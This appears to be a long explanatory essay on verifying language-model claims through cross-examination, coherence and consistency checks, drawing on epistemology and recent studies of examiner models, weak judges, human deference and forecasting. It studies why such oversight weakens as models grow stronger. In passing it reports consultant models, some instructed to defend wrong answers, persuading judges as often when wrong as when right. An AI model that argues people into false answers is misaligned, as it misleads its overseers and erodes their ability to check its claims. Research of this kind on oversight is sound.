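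The researchers also tried removing the follow-up questions, and report a large drop in performance. But they compared the shortened examination with a vote of three full examinations, which differed because the examiner's follow-up questions varied. For GPT-3, the shortened examination's combined score for precision and recall was at most one point lower than that of a single full examination on three of the four question sets. On the fourth, PopQA, it scored 68.3 rather than 72.2. GPT-3's likelihood ratio on PopQA was about 1.9 without follow-ups, 2.3 with them, and 2.8 with follow-ups and voting. Repeating the examination and taking a vote seems to have helped at least as much as asking follow-up questions.

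In about 60% of the 96 examinations that the researchers read by hand, the examiner paraphrased the original question. ChatGPT broke the claim into smaller questions in about 75% of its examinations, but GPT-3 did so in about 10%. For example, to test the claim that Edmund is the second oldest of the four Pevensie children in the Narnia books, ChatGPT asked for the birth order, then the children's ages, and then who came second in the list. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this difference may be why ChatGPT was the better examiner.

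In about half of the cases where the examiner caught a false claim, all of the examinee's other answers were true, compared with about a fifth of the cases where it missed one. In one of the caught cases, the examinee claimed that Igor Stravinsky was born in Zagreb, but then correctly gave his birthplace as Oranienbaum in Russia, so it had the correct fact available and had failed to use it. Cross-examination therefore seems best at catching false claims when the model has the correct fact available, and much worse at catching mistakes that fit with the model's other mistakes.

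These ratios don't apply to an examiner that knows less than the examinee, a case the study never tested. When ChatGPT examined ChatGPT, the examiner could judge every answer with the same knowledge that had produced it.

The verdicts also don't show whether ChatGPT rejected a claim by LLaMA-7B because the answers contradicted one another or because the claim conflicted with ChatGPT's own knowledge. An examiner of a stronger model would have to separate these reasons. The researchers compared their method only with tests of the examinee's confidence, not with the examiner's judgment of the claim before questioning. It is therefore unclear how much of the ratio would remain if the examiner could judge only whether the answers were coherent. One could find out by recording whether the examiner can judge each claim before questioning and then looking only at the claims it can't.

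### When agreement is evidence

Philosophers have studied a purer version of this question, in which nobody knows anything about the subject except what the witnesses say. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that even unreliable witnesses can establish a story if they tell it independently. A witness could tell many different false stories, so several witnesses would be unlikely to tell the same one by chance.

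Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010), uses the example of a crime with ten suspects, each equally likely to be guilty. Suppose that two witnesses come forward, that each names the guilty person 40% of the time, and that their mistakes fall evenly on the nine innocent suspects. If a single witness names Smith, the chance that Smith did it is 40%. Now suppose that both name Smith, without having spoken to each other. They both name the guilty person 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. They both name the same innocent person only

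9 × (0.6 / 9)² = 4%

of the time, because two mistaken witnesses usually pick different people. They therefore agree 20% of the time and are right in 16 of those 20 cases, or 80%. Each witness alone is more likely to be wrong than right, but together they make a fairly strong case.

If the second witness just repeats what the first one said, the chance stays at 40%. The cases in between are less obvious.

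| How the second testimony is related to the first | Chance that the person both name is guilty |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | 80% |
| Copied one time in ten | 66% |
| Copied half the time | 47% |
| Always copied | 40% |
| Never copied, but every mistake falls on the same innocent person | 31% |

Even a little copying makes the witnesses' agreement much weaker evidence, because it mostly adds cases in which both are wrong. In the last row, the witnesses never speak to each other, but one innocent suspect looks just like the criminal. Both witnesses are fooled 36% of the time and both are right 16% of the time, so their agreement makes Smith's guilt less likely than a single testimony would.

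Agreement is also stronger evidence when a question has more possible answers. Suppose that two independent witnesses are each right 60% of the time. If they agree on one name out of ten, they are right 95% of the time. If they agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right only 69% of the time, because two wrong answers always match. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, makes a related point. Two witnesses who both say that Steve did it agree completely, and so do two who both say that it was Steve, Martin or David, but the first agreement is more striking. An examiner should therefore ask for a date or a name where possible.

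Lewis thought that each witness needed some credibility to begin with. He wrote that "the coherence of a novel" is no reason to believe that its events happened. Laurence BonJour disagreed. In the 1980s he defended coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. He argued that if independent witnesses agree enough, we will eventually have to believe them, even if they are known liars.

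The likelihood ratio answers this for the suspects. A witness who is right 40% of the time names Smith with a probability of 0.4 if he is guilty and 0.6 / 9 if he isn't, which is a ratio of 6. The odds of Smith's guilt start at 1 to 9. One such witness makes them 6 to 9, and two make them 36 to 9, or 80%. A witness with no credibility is equally likely to name Smith whether or not he is guilty, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If twenty such witnesses all named Smith, the chance that he is guilty would still be 10%. Michael Huemer first gave a proof of this kind in 1997, and Olsson gave a more general one in 2002.

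BonJour's view seems plausible because it is easy to confuse a witness with no credibility with one who is equally likely to lie or tell the truth. With ten suspects, a witness who is right half the time does far better than chance, with a likelihood ratio of 9. Roche explains that liars would have to outnumber truth-tellers nine to one for testimony to be worthless. He uses this to defend coherentism, arguing that if we know nothing about how reliable our beliefs are, we should treat reliable and unreliable sources as equally likely, and then agreement does count as evidence.

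### Coherence and truth

Answers in a cross-examination are more often different statements that fit together than repetitions of the same statement, which are rare. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Olsson, proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of statements is more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent and have some credibility.

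The model in Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), shows why. Suppose that three equally reliable sources each report one statement, and let x be the chance that a source makes its report if the statement is false, divided by the chance if it is true. Let a₀ be the chance, before anyone reports, that all three statements are true, a₁ the chance that exactly one is false, and so on. After the reports, the chance that all three are true is

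a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

Consider two stories that each have a 10% chance of being completely true. If the first isn't completely true, exactly two of its statements are false. The second has a 20% chance of containing one false statement and a 70% chance of all of its statements being false. If the sources are good (x = 0.1), the first story ends up 92% likely to be true and the second 83%. If the sources are poor (x = 0.5), the first ends up 31% likely and the second 35%. Whichever story a measure ranks as more coherent, there is a level of reliability at which that story is less likely to be true than the other. So an examiner can't judge how likely a story is to be true without some idea of how reliable the examinee is.

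Wouter Meijs and Igor Douven, in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (2007), suggest ways for coherentists to resist both results. One is to hold more things fixed when comparing two sets of statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this among the most promising, though holding too much fixed would make the connection between coherence and truth trivial. Huemer later withdrew his own argument against coherentism because he no longer accepted its definitions of independence and of having no credibility. Poston's *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (2021) examines the results with a different account of coherence, in which statements cohere when one helps explain another.

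Other philosophers accept the proofs but deny that they matter much in practice. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one, for almost all the established measures. In *Why Coherence Matters* (2023), Hartmann and Trpin propose a new measure that they say tracks truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably our best guide to truth when we lack more direct evidence.

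An examiner doesn't need to take a side in most of this debate, because a tendency for coherent stories to be true would be useful even with exceptions. A more serious problem is that the standard models behind these results assume independent sources, while an AI model's answers all come from one source.

### Answers from one model

Bovens and Hartmann describe two ways for sources to lose their independence. In their murder story, one witness says that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together, but that is little evidence that they are true if the witnesses have discussed their accounts with each other. It is also little evidence if all three saw only the jacket, and two of them guessed the rest and reported their guesses as facts.

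Both can happen in a single conversation with a model. It can repeat its earlier answers, as the copying witness does, or work out a supporting answer from the claim itself. In the octahedron example, the examinee said that three edges meet at each vertex, which follows from twelve edges and the false claim of eight vertices. The model may not have got the number this way, but if it did, the answer adds no support to the claim.

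Separate copies of a model can't see each other's answers, but they can all give the same wrong one. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that four types of error detection all have trouble with these self-consistent errors.

The answers aren't all copies of one another, though. If they were, the ratio in Cohen and colleagues' study would have been close to 1, unless the examiner's own knowledge produced the whole effect. A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time, and then its answers more closely resemble those of independent witnesses who wrongly identify different people. An examiner will usually face a mixture of guesses and self-consistent errors.

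The mixture limits what a pass can show. Suppose that a share s of a model's false claims are self-consistent errors that pass as easily as true claims do. Then the chance that a false claim passes is at least s times the chance that a true one does, so

L ≤ 1 / s.

If one false claim in five is a self-consistent error, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 5, even if the examiner catches every other false claim. For ChatGPT on PopQA, the ratio was 5.3, so self-consistent errors can't have been more than about 19% of the false claims. More questions can expose more of the guesses, but they don't raise this limit unless some of them also expose contradictions in the self-consistent errors.

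## How a pass loses value as the model gets stronger

A stronger model makes fewer errors, but the ones it still makes may be harder to catch. When a model only half knows something, its wrong answers tend to change each time it is asked. Questioning exposes many of these inconsistent errors, and further training may correct many of them. Questioning doesn't expose self-consistent errors. If training doesn't correct them either, they make up a growing share of the remaining errors, which lowers the upper limit on the likelihood ratio of a pass.

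### An example with two models

Suppose that 30 of every 100 claims by model A are false. Ten of these are self-consistent errors, which always pass. The other 20 are inconsistent errors, and the examiner catches 90% of them. The examiner also wrongly rejects 10% of true claims. So 12 of the 30 false claims pass, or 40%, and

L = 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25.

Model B knows more. Only 12 of every 100 of its claims are false, but ten of those are still self-consistent errors. The same examiner now passes 10.2 of the 12 on average, or 85%, and

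L = 0.90 / 0.85 ≈ 1.06.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are true | 70% | 88% |
| Self-consistent errors | 10% | 10% |
| Inconsistent errors | 20% | 2% |
| True claims that pass | 90% | 90% |
| False claims that pass | 40% | 85% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| Chance of truth after a pass | 84% | 88.6% |
| Chance of truth after a rejection | 28% | 83% |

A claim that has passed deserves more trust if it comes from B than if it comes from A. But passing the examination raised the chance that A's claim is true by 14 percentage points and barely raised it for B's. Rejections also lose value, because B makes so few inconsistent errors that most of its rejected claims are true.

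A pass loses value because the mix of errors changes, not because there are fewer of them. If both kinds of error had fallen in the same proportion, B would make four self-consistent errors and eight others. The ratio would still be 2.25, and a pass would raise the chance that B is right from 88% to 94%.

Catching 90% of inconsistent errors is also generous. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that models reviewing other models' work found between 35% and 58% of the errors of fact, depending on the reviewer. Reviewing is not the same as questioning, but if the examiner caught only half of the inconsistent errors, the ratio would be 1.35 for A and 0.98 for B. (It can drop below 1 because the example lets every self-consistent error pass while the examiner rejects a tenth of the true claims. If false alarms hit both equally often, the ratio would approach 1 from above.)

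With a ratio this close to 1, nearly all the trust in B's claims has to come from its 88% accuracy. Someone has to measure that accuracy on questions with known answers, and B may do much worse on questions that nobody can check, such as the unsolved ones in *UQ*. If B were right on 30% of such questions and made the same mix of errors, a pass would raise the chance that a claim is true from 30% to 31%.

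### The errors that larger models keep

The main evidence that self-consistent errors are harder to get rid of comes from *Too Consistent to Detect*. The researchers recorded each model's "greedy" answer to a question, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next word, then drew 15 more answers with some randomness. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if even one differed in meaning.

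The experiment used nine models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. As the models got larger, inconsistent errors fell sharply, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so.

Models A and B follow this pattern, but a steady count doesn't mean that the same errors persisted. A larger model may correct some of a smaller model's self-consistent errors and make others consistently where the smaller model's answers varied. Whether the errors persisted or were replaced matters a great deal to a developer trying to reduce them, but not to the examiner, since the ratio depends only on the mix.

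The researchers also tested how well several methods tell right answers from wrong ones. They report the AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. One method, semantic entropy, draws ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

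| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Detector trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's activity | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy's score collapsed partly because of how the test was built. The researchers selected self-consistent errors because the answers agreed, so a method that looks for disagreement can't detect them. Right answers sometimes vary, which is probably why semantic entropy did worse than chance. The results for the other methods are more informative because those methods don't look for disagreement, and they all did worse on self-consistent errors too. The detector trained on internal activity still scored 0.79, so the model's activity differs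 somewhat between these errors and right answers, but an examiner who sees only the answers can't use that difference.

The second model helped because it often didn't share the error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Part of the reason must be that the larger model knew more of the answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) looked at cases where GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a hard science question wrong. They chose the same wrong option in 50% to 71% of these cases, depending on the Claude model, whereas their general preferences for certain options would have produced 27% to 38%. The two results are compatible because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had just three wrong options. Still, the comparison shows that 9.6% is not a general estimate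 of how rarely models share errors.

Repeating a question is also a much weaker test than cross-examination. Varied questions would probably expose some of the self-consistent errors in these counts, as they did with the claim about Stravinsky's birthplace, so a good examiner might reduce B's ten to six or seven. The researchers didn't test how many errors varied questions would expose.

### Tests on newer models

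The nine models date from 2024, and size is only one way models improve. They can also improve by reasoning in writing before they answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolates the effect of this reasoning with Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without it. Qwen3 uses the same parameters in both modes, so any difference must come from the reasoning. Althoubi tested two sizes of the model on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with eight answers per question.

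With reasoning, the share of problems on which the models got fewer than half of their answers right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. But their wrong answers became more alike. In all ten comparisons, two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning than without it. For the larger model on competition mathematics, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. This might have happened only because the remaining problems were harder, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that the model had got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The result held in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems.

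So reasoning produced fewer but more consistent errors, much like the change from A to B. Agreement among the eight answers still separated right from wrong well. For the larger model, the AUROC fell modestly, from 0.96 to 0.94 on the competition mathematics and from 0.89 to 0.83 on the other four sets. A drop as steep as the one from 2.25 to 1.06 is therefore not inevitable.

Errors can also become steadier without the model learning anything. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models, which only continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. All had 7 to 14 billion parameters. On 22,267 factual questions, the instruction-following versions made 10 to 35 times as many errors to which they gave a probability of at least 95%. The researchers drew ten more answers to each question behind these errors, and for 68.4% of the errors,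 all ten repeated the same false name. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 for the base models and 0.51 for the instruction-following versions. The latter were also less accurate on the factual questions, so an examiner who took their steadiness as a sign that they knew more would have been wrong.

Ding's study covers larger commercial models. Fifty-three people on a graduate course put questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, to models of the GPT-4.1 family 50 times. Suppose that an answer passes if at least 80% of the repetitions agree. GPT-4.1 mini was right on 52% of the questions and on 64% of those where its answer passed. This gives a ratio of

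L = (0.64 / 0.36) / (0.52 / 0.48) ≈ 1.6.

For the full GPT-4.1 on the same questions, the figures were 48% and 52%, which give a ratio of about 1.2. In a smaller test of 48 questions, the ratio was about 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.3 for the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

These numbers fit the idea that passes lose value, but they are weak evidence for the mechanism. Both larger models were surer than their smaller counterparts on these questions, but neither was more accurate. The ratio for GPT-4.1 mini was only 1.3 and 1.4 in two other groups of runs. Ding also notes that a minority of the questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong official answer. A model that consistently gives the right answer to such a question appears to make a self-consistent error. This problem gets worse as models improve, because flawed questions account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

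*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with varied questions instead of repeated ones. Each model produced something and then judged it in a separate prompt. For example, it might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer it. The researchers compared the results with mistakes the models had made on medical cases, which doctors had confirmed as mistakes. Within any one model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict whether the model made mistakes involving that concept. The estimate is imprecise, and the tests checked how a model handles a concept, not whether a particular claim is true. Still, consistency would have given an examiner little help in finding the subjects on which a model is safe to rely on.

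None of these studies counts how many of a strong model's errors survive a varied cross-examination, so we can't replace the invented figure of ten with a measured one.

### Examiners who fall behind

The example kept the examiner's skill fixed and assumed that the examiner caught inconsistent errors as easily in B as in A. An examiner that falls behind the examinee may catch fewer of these errors, because it doesn't think of the revealing question or can't follow the answer.

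Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give an example of the first problem in *When does debate help a weak judge?* A stronger model wrote a program for a puzzle about trees, which are diagrams that branch out from a single root. The program had to build a tree with n points whose branch sizes add up to s. A branch's size is the number of points in it, including the point where it starts, and the whole tree counts as a branch. The total is smallest when every other point is joined directly to the root. The whole tree then counts for n and each of the other n − 1 points counts for 1, so the total is 2n − 1. The program ruled out only totals below n, so it would have tried to build a tree with three points and a total of 3, although the smallest possible total is 5.

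The judge, a weaker model, worked through the examples supplied with the puzzle and one trivial case, put the results in a table, and accepted the program. When a second copy of the stronger model pointed out the case of three points, the judge worked through it and rejected the program. The judge was able to follow the decisive check but hadn't thought of it itself.

In another case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result for n = 0. But the judge wrote a table that wrongly showed the program handling n = 0 as a special case, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

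The researchers tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how much the judge's verdicts improved when it heard a critic as well as the solution's author. The gain is in points on a 100-point score that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Solved alone (stronger model / judge) | Gain from a critic |
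|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 |

Two of the pairs had the same nine-point gap on the same kind of task, but the critic helped in one and hardly at all in the other, so the size of the gap doesn't explain these results. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the objections for itself. When gpt-oss-20B heard only the author, 82% of its correct verdicts involved real checking, but only 31% did once a critic took part. It tended to summarise the critic's argument instead.

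The judges in this experiment asked no questions, so it measures a critic's help rather than cross-examination. But an examiner who only summarises an objection would probably do the same with an examinee's reply.

Kenton and colleagues' older experiments are closer to cross-examination, because their judges asked the consultant probing questions. The consultant convinced the judges equally often whether its preferred answer was right or wrong, and cutting the exchange from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy. However, the judges could ask anything and were given no consistency rules to apply, so they might have done better with a method.

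### People as examiners

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) did suggest a method, and its first study is probably the closest to cross-examination by people. The researchers asked 192 participants four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed between two possible answers, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. The instructions recommended asking for specific facts first, asking for detailed reasoning, and presenting each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of each participant's four.

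Participants were right 71% of the time after questioning the model, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied its original answers.

The figures also give a rough likelihood ratio. Each participant faced one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got that question right. The wrong answer therefore passed in the other 120 cases, or 62.5%. For the overall accuracy to be 71%, participants must have accepted about 82% of the model's right answers, so

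L ≈ 0.82 / 0.625 ≈ 1.3.

If a participant accepted the model's answer, the chance that it was right rose from 75% to about 80%.

Even this ratio partly reflects luck. The researchers read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had argued for the right answer this time, without openly contradicting itself later. In 40, the participant had drawn out a contradiction or learned something useful by probing. Questioning therefore exposed about 21% of the wrong answers, while participants turned down about 18% of the right ones. (Participants spent about seven minutes on each question, and more committed examiners might do better.)

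An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging. People who talked to a model did better than people or the model alone, and the researchers suggested that cross-examination had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they had gone beyond a single exchange with the model. People may just have talked longer about harder questions. But the results also fit a simple strategy in which people answer when they know the answer and otherwise defer to the model. That strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't, so its benefit shrinks as models learn more.

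Recchia and colleagues' second study shows how strong deference can be. They showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answer and argument for each question, and asked them to research the question online for about 20 minutes. The freelancers knew the model was usually but not always right. After their research they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. They may have found support for one part of the argument and taken it as support for the conclusion. Nobody cross-examined the model in this study, but an examiner who checks a fluent reply piece by piece could make the same mistake. If nine of the reply's ten facts are correct, each one the examiner confirms makes the false one seem more believable.

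### What would keep the ratio up

Improving the examiner in the obvious ways would do little for model B. If it caught every inconsistent error, the ratio would rise from 1.06 to 1.08. If it also stopped rejecting true claims, the ratio would reach 1.2. But if it caught half of the self-consistent errors, with everything else as before, the ratio would be

L = 0.90 / (5.2 / 12) ≈ 2.1,

and a pass would raise the chance of truth from 88% to 94%. An examiner of a strong model should therefore spend its questions on errors that the model would repeat, even if most such questions find nothing.

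The examiner's best chance of catching a consistent error is to ask about related facts that the model probably learned separately. For example, an octahedron consists of two square pyramids joined at their bases. A model that always gives it eight corners might still count correctly if the examiner describes the joined pyramids without using the word "octahedron". The shape has four corners around the middle, one at the top and one at the bottom, for a total of six. An examiner who doesn't know this description could ask a separate copy of the model for other ways to build the shape, though the copy might get those wrong too.

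Developers could also make a model's errors less consistent. Huang and colleagues limited how strongly training can push a model towards one answer when the model has little basis for preferring that answer. In Mistral-7B, this reduced high-confidence errors by up to 35% compared with the standard method. Suppose their method turned 35% of B's self-consistent errors into inconsistent ones. B would be wrong just as often, but the ratio would rise from 1.06 to about 1.5 because the examiner could catch most of the newly inconsistent errors.

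Arguments for both sides might reduce examiners' deference to the model. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, half of the participants read the model's arguments for each of the two answers before they questioned it. They did better than the other half on questions the model had got wrong, though not significantly better overall. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a single objection from a critic worked about as well as a full debate, so this kind of help may not need many rounds.

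None of this is necessary where an interactive proof exists. For other questions, an examiner may have to look beyond the model's own answers. One option is peer prediction, which scores answers by how well they help predict other models' answers.

### Measuring the decline

No one seems to have measured how the likelihood ratio of a pass in cross-examination changes with the capability gap. Contradictions between a chess engine's evaluations become rarer as it searches deeper, but this doesn't show how often its wrong evaluations pass.

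The nearest evidence comes from consultancy. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result. Half of the consultants were defending a wrong answer, so these results imply that the ratio fell. As an invented example, suppose that a judge accepts 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones from a weak consultant. It agrees 65% of the time and is right equally often, and the ratio is 1.6. With a stronger consultant, it might accept 85% of true claims and 70% of false ones. It then agrees 77.5% of the time but is right only 57.5% of the time, and the ratio is 1.2. With any figures, if agreement rises and accuracy falls, the judge must be accepting more false claims, and the ratio must fall. Letting the judges ask questions made little difference. The main task was reading comprehension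 with a text that the judges couldn't see, so the gap between judge and consultant was mostly one of knowledge.

Results from debate look better. Recchia and colleagues describe a study by Engels and colleagues in which stronger judges did better, and judges did no worse when the debaters were stronger. But the questions stayed equally hard, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

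The ratio was 1.3 for people questioning GPT-3.5, while the near-chance results of non-experts questioning Claude Opus 4.5 imply a ratio of about 1. This fits a decline as models get stronger, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to establish one. In particular, the researchers told Opus 4.5 to defend its answer, and nobody told GPT-3.5 to do so.

A direct test would use the same examiner and method of questioning on a series of increasingly capable models. The questions would need known answers that the examiner couldn't work out alone. The researchers would record how often true and false claims pass, and separately count the false claims that each model repeats when asked again. The hardest part would be finding enough errors in the strongest models. If a model is wrong on 2% of 1,000 questions, the researchers have only 20 false claims from which to estimate how often such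 claims pass. The estimate could easily be off by 20 percentage points, and a handful of mistakes in the answer key could change it greatly.

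## Whether a more consistent model is a more accurate one

Someone who can't judge a model's individual claims may still have to decide which of two models to consult. If the more consistent model were usually the more accurate one, they could choose without knowing the right answers. This would help most with forecasts, because nobody can check a forecast about 2028 until 2028. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using events whose outcomes they could look up.

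They used ten rules of probability. Some were familiar, such as the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Others combined several forecasts. For example, if a model gives a bill a 40% chance of passing its first vote and a 50% chance of becoming law if it does, the model should give a 20% chance that both happen.

### Inconsistency as a betting profit

To compare violations of different rules, the researchers measured each one by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. They call this the arbitrage measure.

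Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. In the researchers' imaginary market, a trader can replace each forecast with a better one. A trader who moves a forecast from a to b receives ln(b/a) dollars if the forecast event occurs and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) dollars if it doesn't. A negative amount is a loss. The trader does best here by lowering both forecasts by about five points, to 45% and 55%.

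| Outcome | Moving 50% to 45% | Moving 60% to 55% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | −10.65 cents | +11.66 cents | +1.0 cent |
| It doesn't happen | +9.62 cents | −8.61 cents | +1.0 cent |

The trader gains about a cent either way. For an event and its opposite, the general formula gives the same result:

−2 ln(√(0.5 × 0.4) + √(0.5 × 0.6)) ≈ 0.01.

The researchers counted any score of 0.01 or more as a failure. When two forecasts should add up to 100%, answers of 50% and 51% score only about 0.0001, so a little random variation barely raises a model's score. Answers of 89% and 1% are ten points off, as are 50% and 60%, but they score higher, at nearly 0.06, because the same error raises the score more when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%.

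### How well consistency predicted accuracy

Paleka and colleagues collected 242 questions from two forecasting websites and had a model write 1,000 more from news articles. All the questions were about events in 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. They tested eight models as forecasters, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, some with more than one style of prompt.

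The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better for both the Brier score and the arbitrage measure, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
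| Two conditional probabilities in a chain | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Two events both happening | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| At least one of two events happening | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

How well consistency predicts accuracy depends heavily on which rule is tested. On the news questions, forecasters that broke the rule about opposites more badly tended to be slightly more accurate, so choosing models by that rule alone would have favoured the worse ones. Consistency with the rules about conditional probability was a good predictor of accuracy on both sets of questions.

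Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation arises partly because better models tend to be better at everything. They compared the forecasters' Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found correlations of 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. If the knowledge that MMLU measures were the only link between consistency and accuracy, the correlations between consistency and accuracy couldn't be higher than these. For the conditional-probability rule they are 0.92 and 0.71, so the rule seems to measure something that MMLU doesn't.

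That argument is weaker than it looks. There were few forecasters, and some were the same model with a different prompt. The researchers could match them to MMLU results only approximately, and a better test of general ability might explain more of the link. The conditional-probability rule also stands out partly because it was the best of ten. The score for all ten rules together beat MMLU by only 0.07 and 0.11. (A second measure, based on how far the forecasts stray from those of a consistent forecaster with some random error, did better, at 0.85 and 0.66.)

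### Newer models and a forecaster that knows nothing

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) repeated the comparison with 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model received a stock's returns over the previous 60 days and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. There were 14 questions for each stock, each asked in a separate conversation. Andrews and Sarkar then used de Finetti's theorem to test each set of forecasts against all the rules of probability at once.

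Their score is the guaranteed profit per dollar staked. It is also the smallest amount by which every forecast must be allowed to change to make the forecasts coherent. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite score 0.05.

The models ranked similarly on consistency and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But they differed much more in consistency than in accuracy. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

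A simple calculation shows how little consistency guarantees here. Imagine a forecaster that gives each of the four ranges a 25% chance without looking at any data, and adds these up for the combinations. Its forecasts are perfectly coherent. Exactly one range occurs each day, so its Brier score over the 14 questions is always

3/14 ≈ 0.214.

It would rank first for consistency, but its accuracy would be near the bottom of the models' range. The correlation of 0.91 therefore describes models built to be useful, and someone could easily build a forecaster that doesn't fit it.

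Some of the newer models may also have been trained on the stock returns, which would make them look more accurate than they are. Consistency also depends on how the questions are asked. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%, and almost perfectly consistent when given all 14 questions at once. Someone comparing two models should therefore use identical wording and put each question in a separate conversation. Averaging repeated answers didn't help much, because 95% of this model's answers were the same in all five repetitions.

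### Correcting inconsistent forecasts

If inconsistency means that something is wrong, removing it might improve the forecasts. An older theorem, which *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends, supports this. It shows that moving an incoherent set of forecasts to the nearest coherent one lowers the total squared error, whatever the outcome. For example, the earlier forecasts of 50% and 60% would be corrected to 45% and 55%.

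| Outcome | Total squared error before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.610 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.410 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |

The gain is certain, but it is only 0.005, whereas finding out whether the event will happen would remove the whole error. The gain is also guaranteed only for the two forecasts together. If the event happens, moving the first forecast from 50% to 45% makes that forecast worse.

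Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that makes corrections of this kind. Given a question, it generates related questions, gets forecasts for the original and related questions from GPT-4o mini, adjusts the forecasts until they satisfy a rule, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used in the adjustment, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

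One round of correction may not make a model's forecasts consistent, even on the chosen rule. Suppose a model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a rewording of it, and 70% for a rewording of the rewording. Correcting the first forecast against the second gives about 55%, and correcting the second against the third gives about 65%, so the corrected forecasts are still ten points apart.

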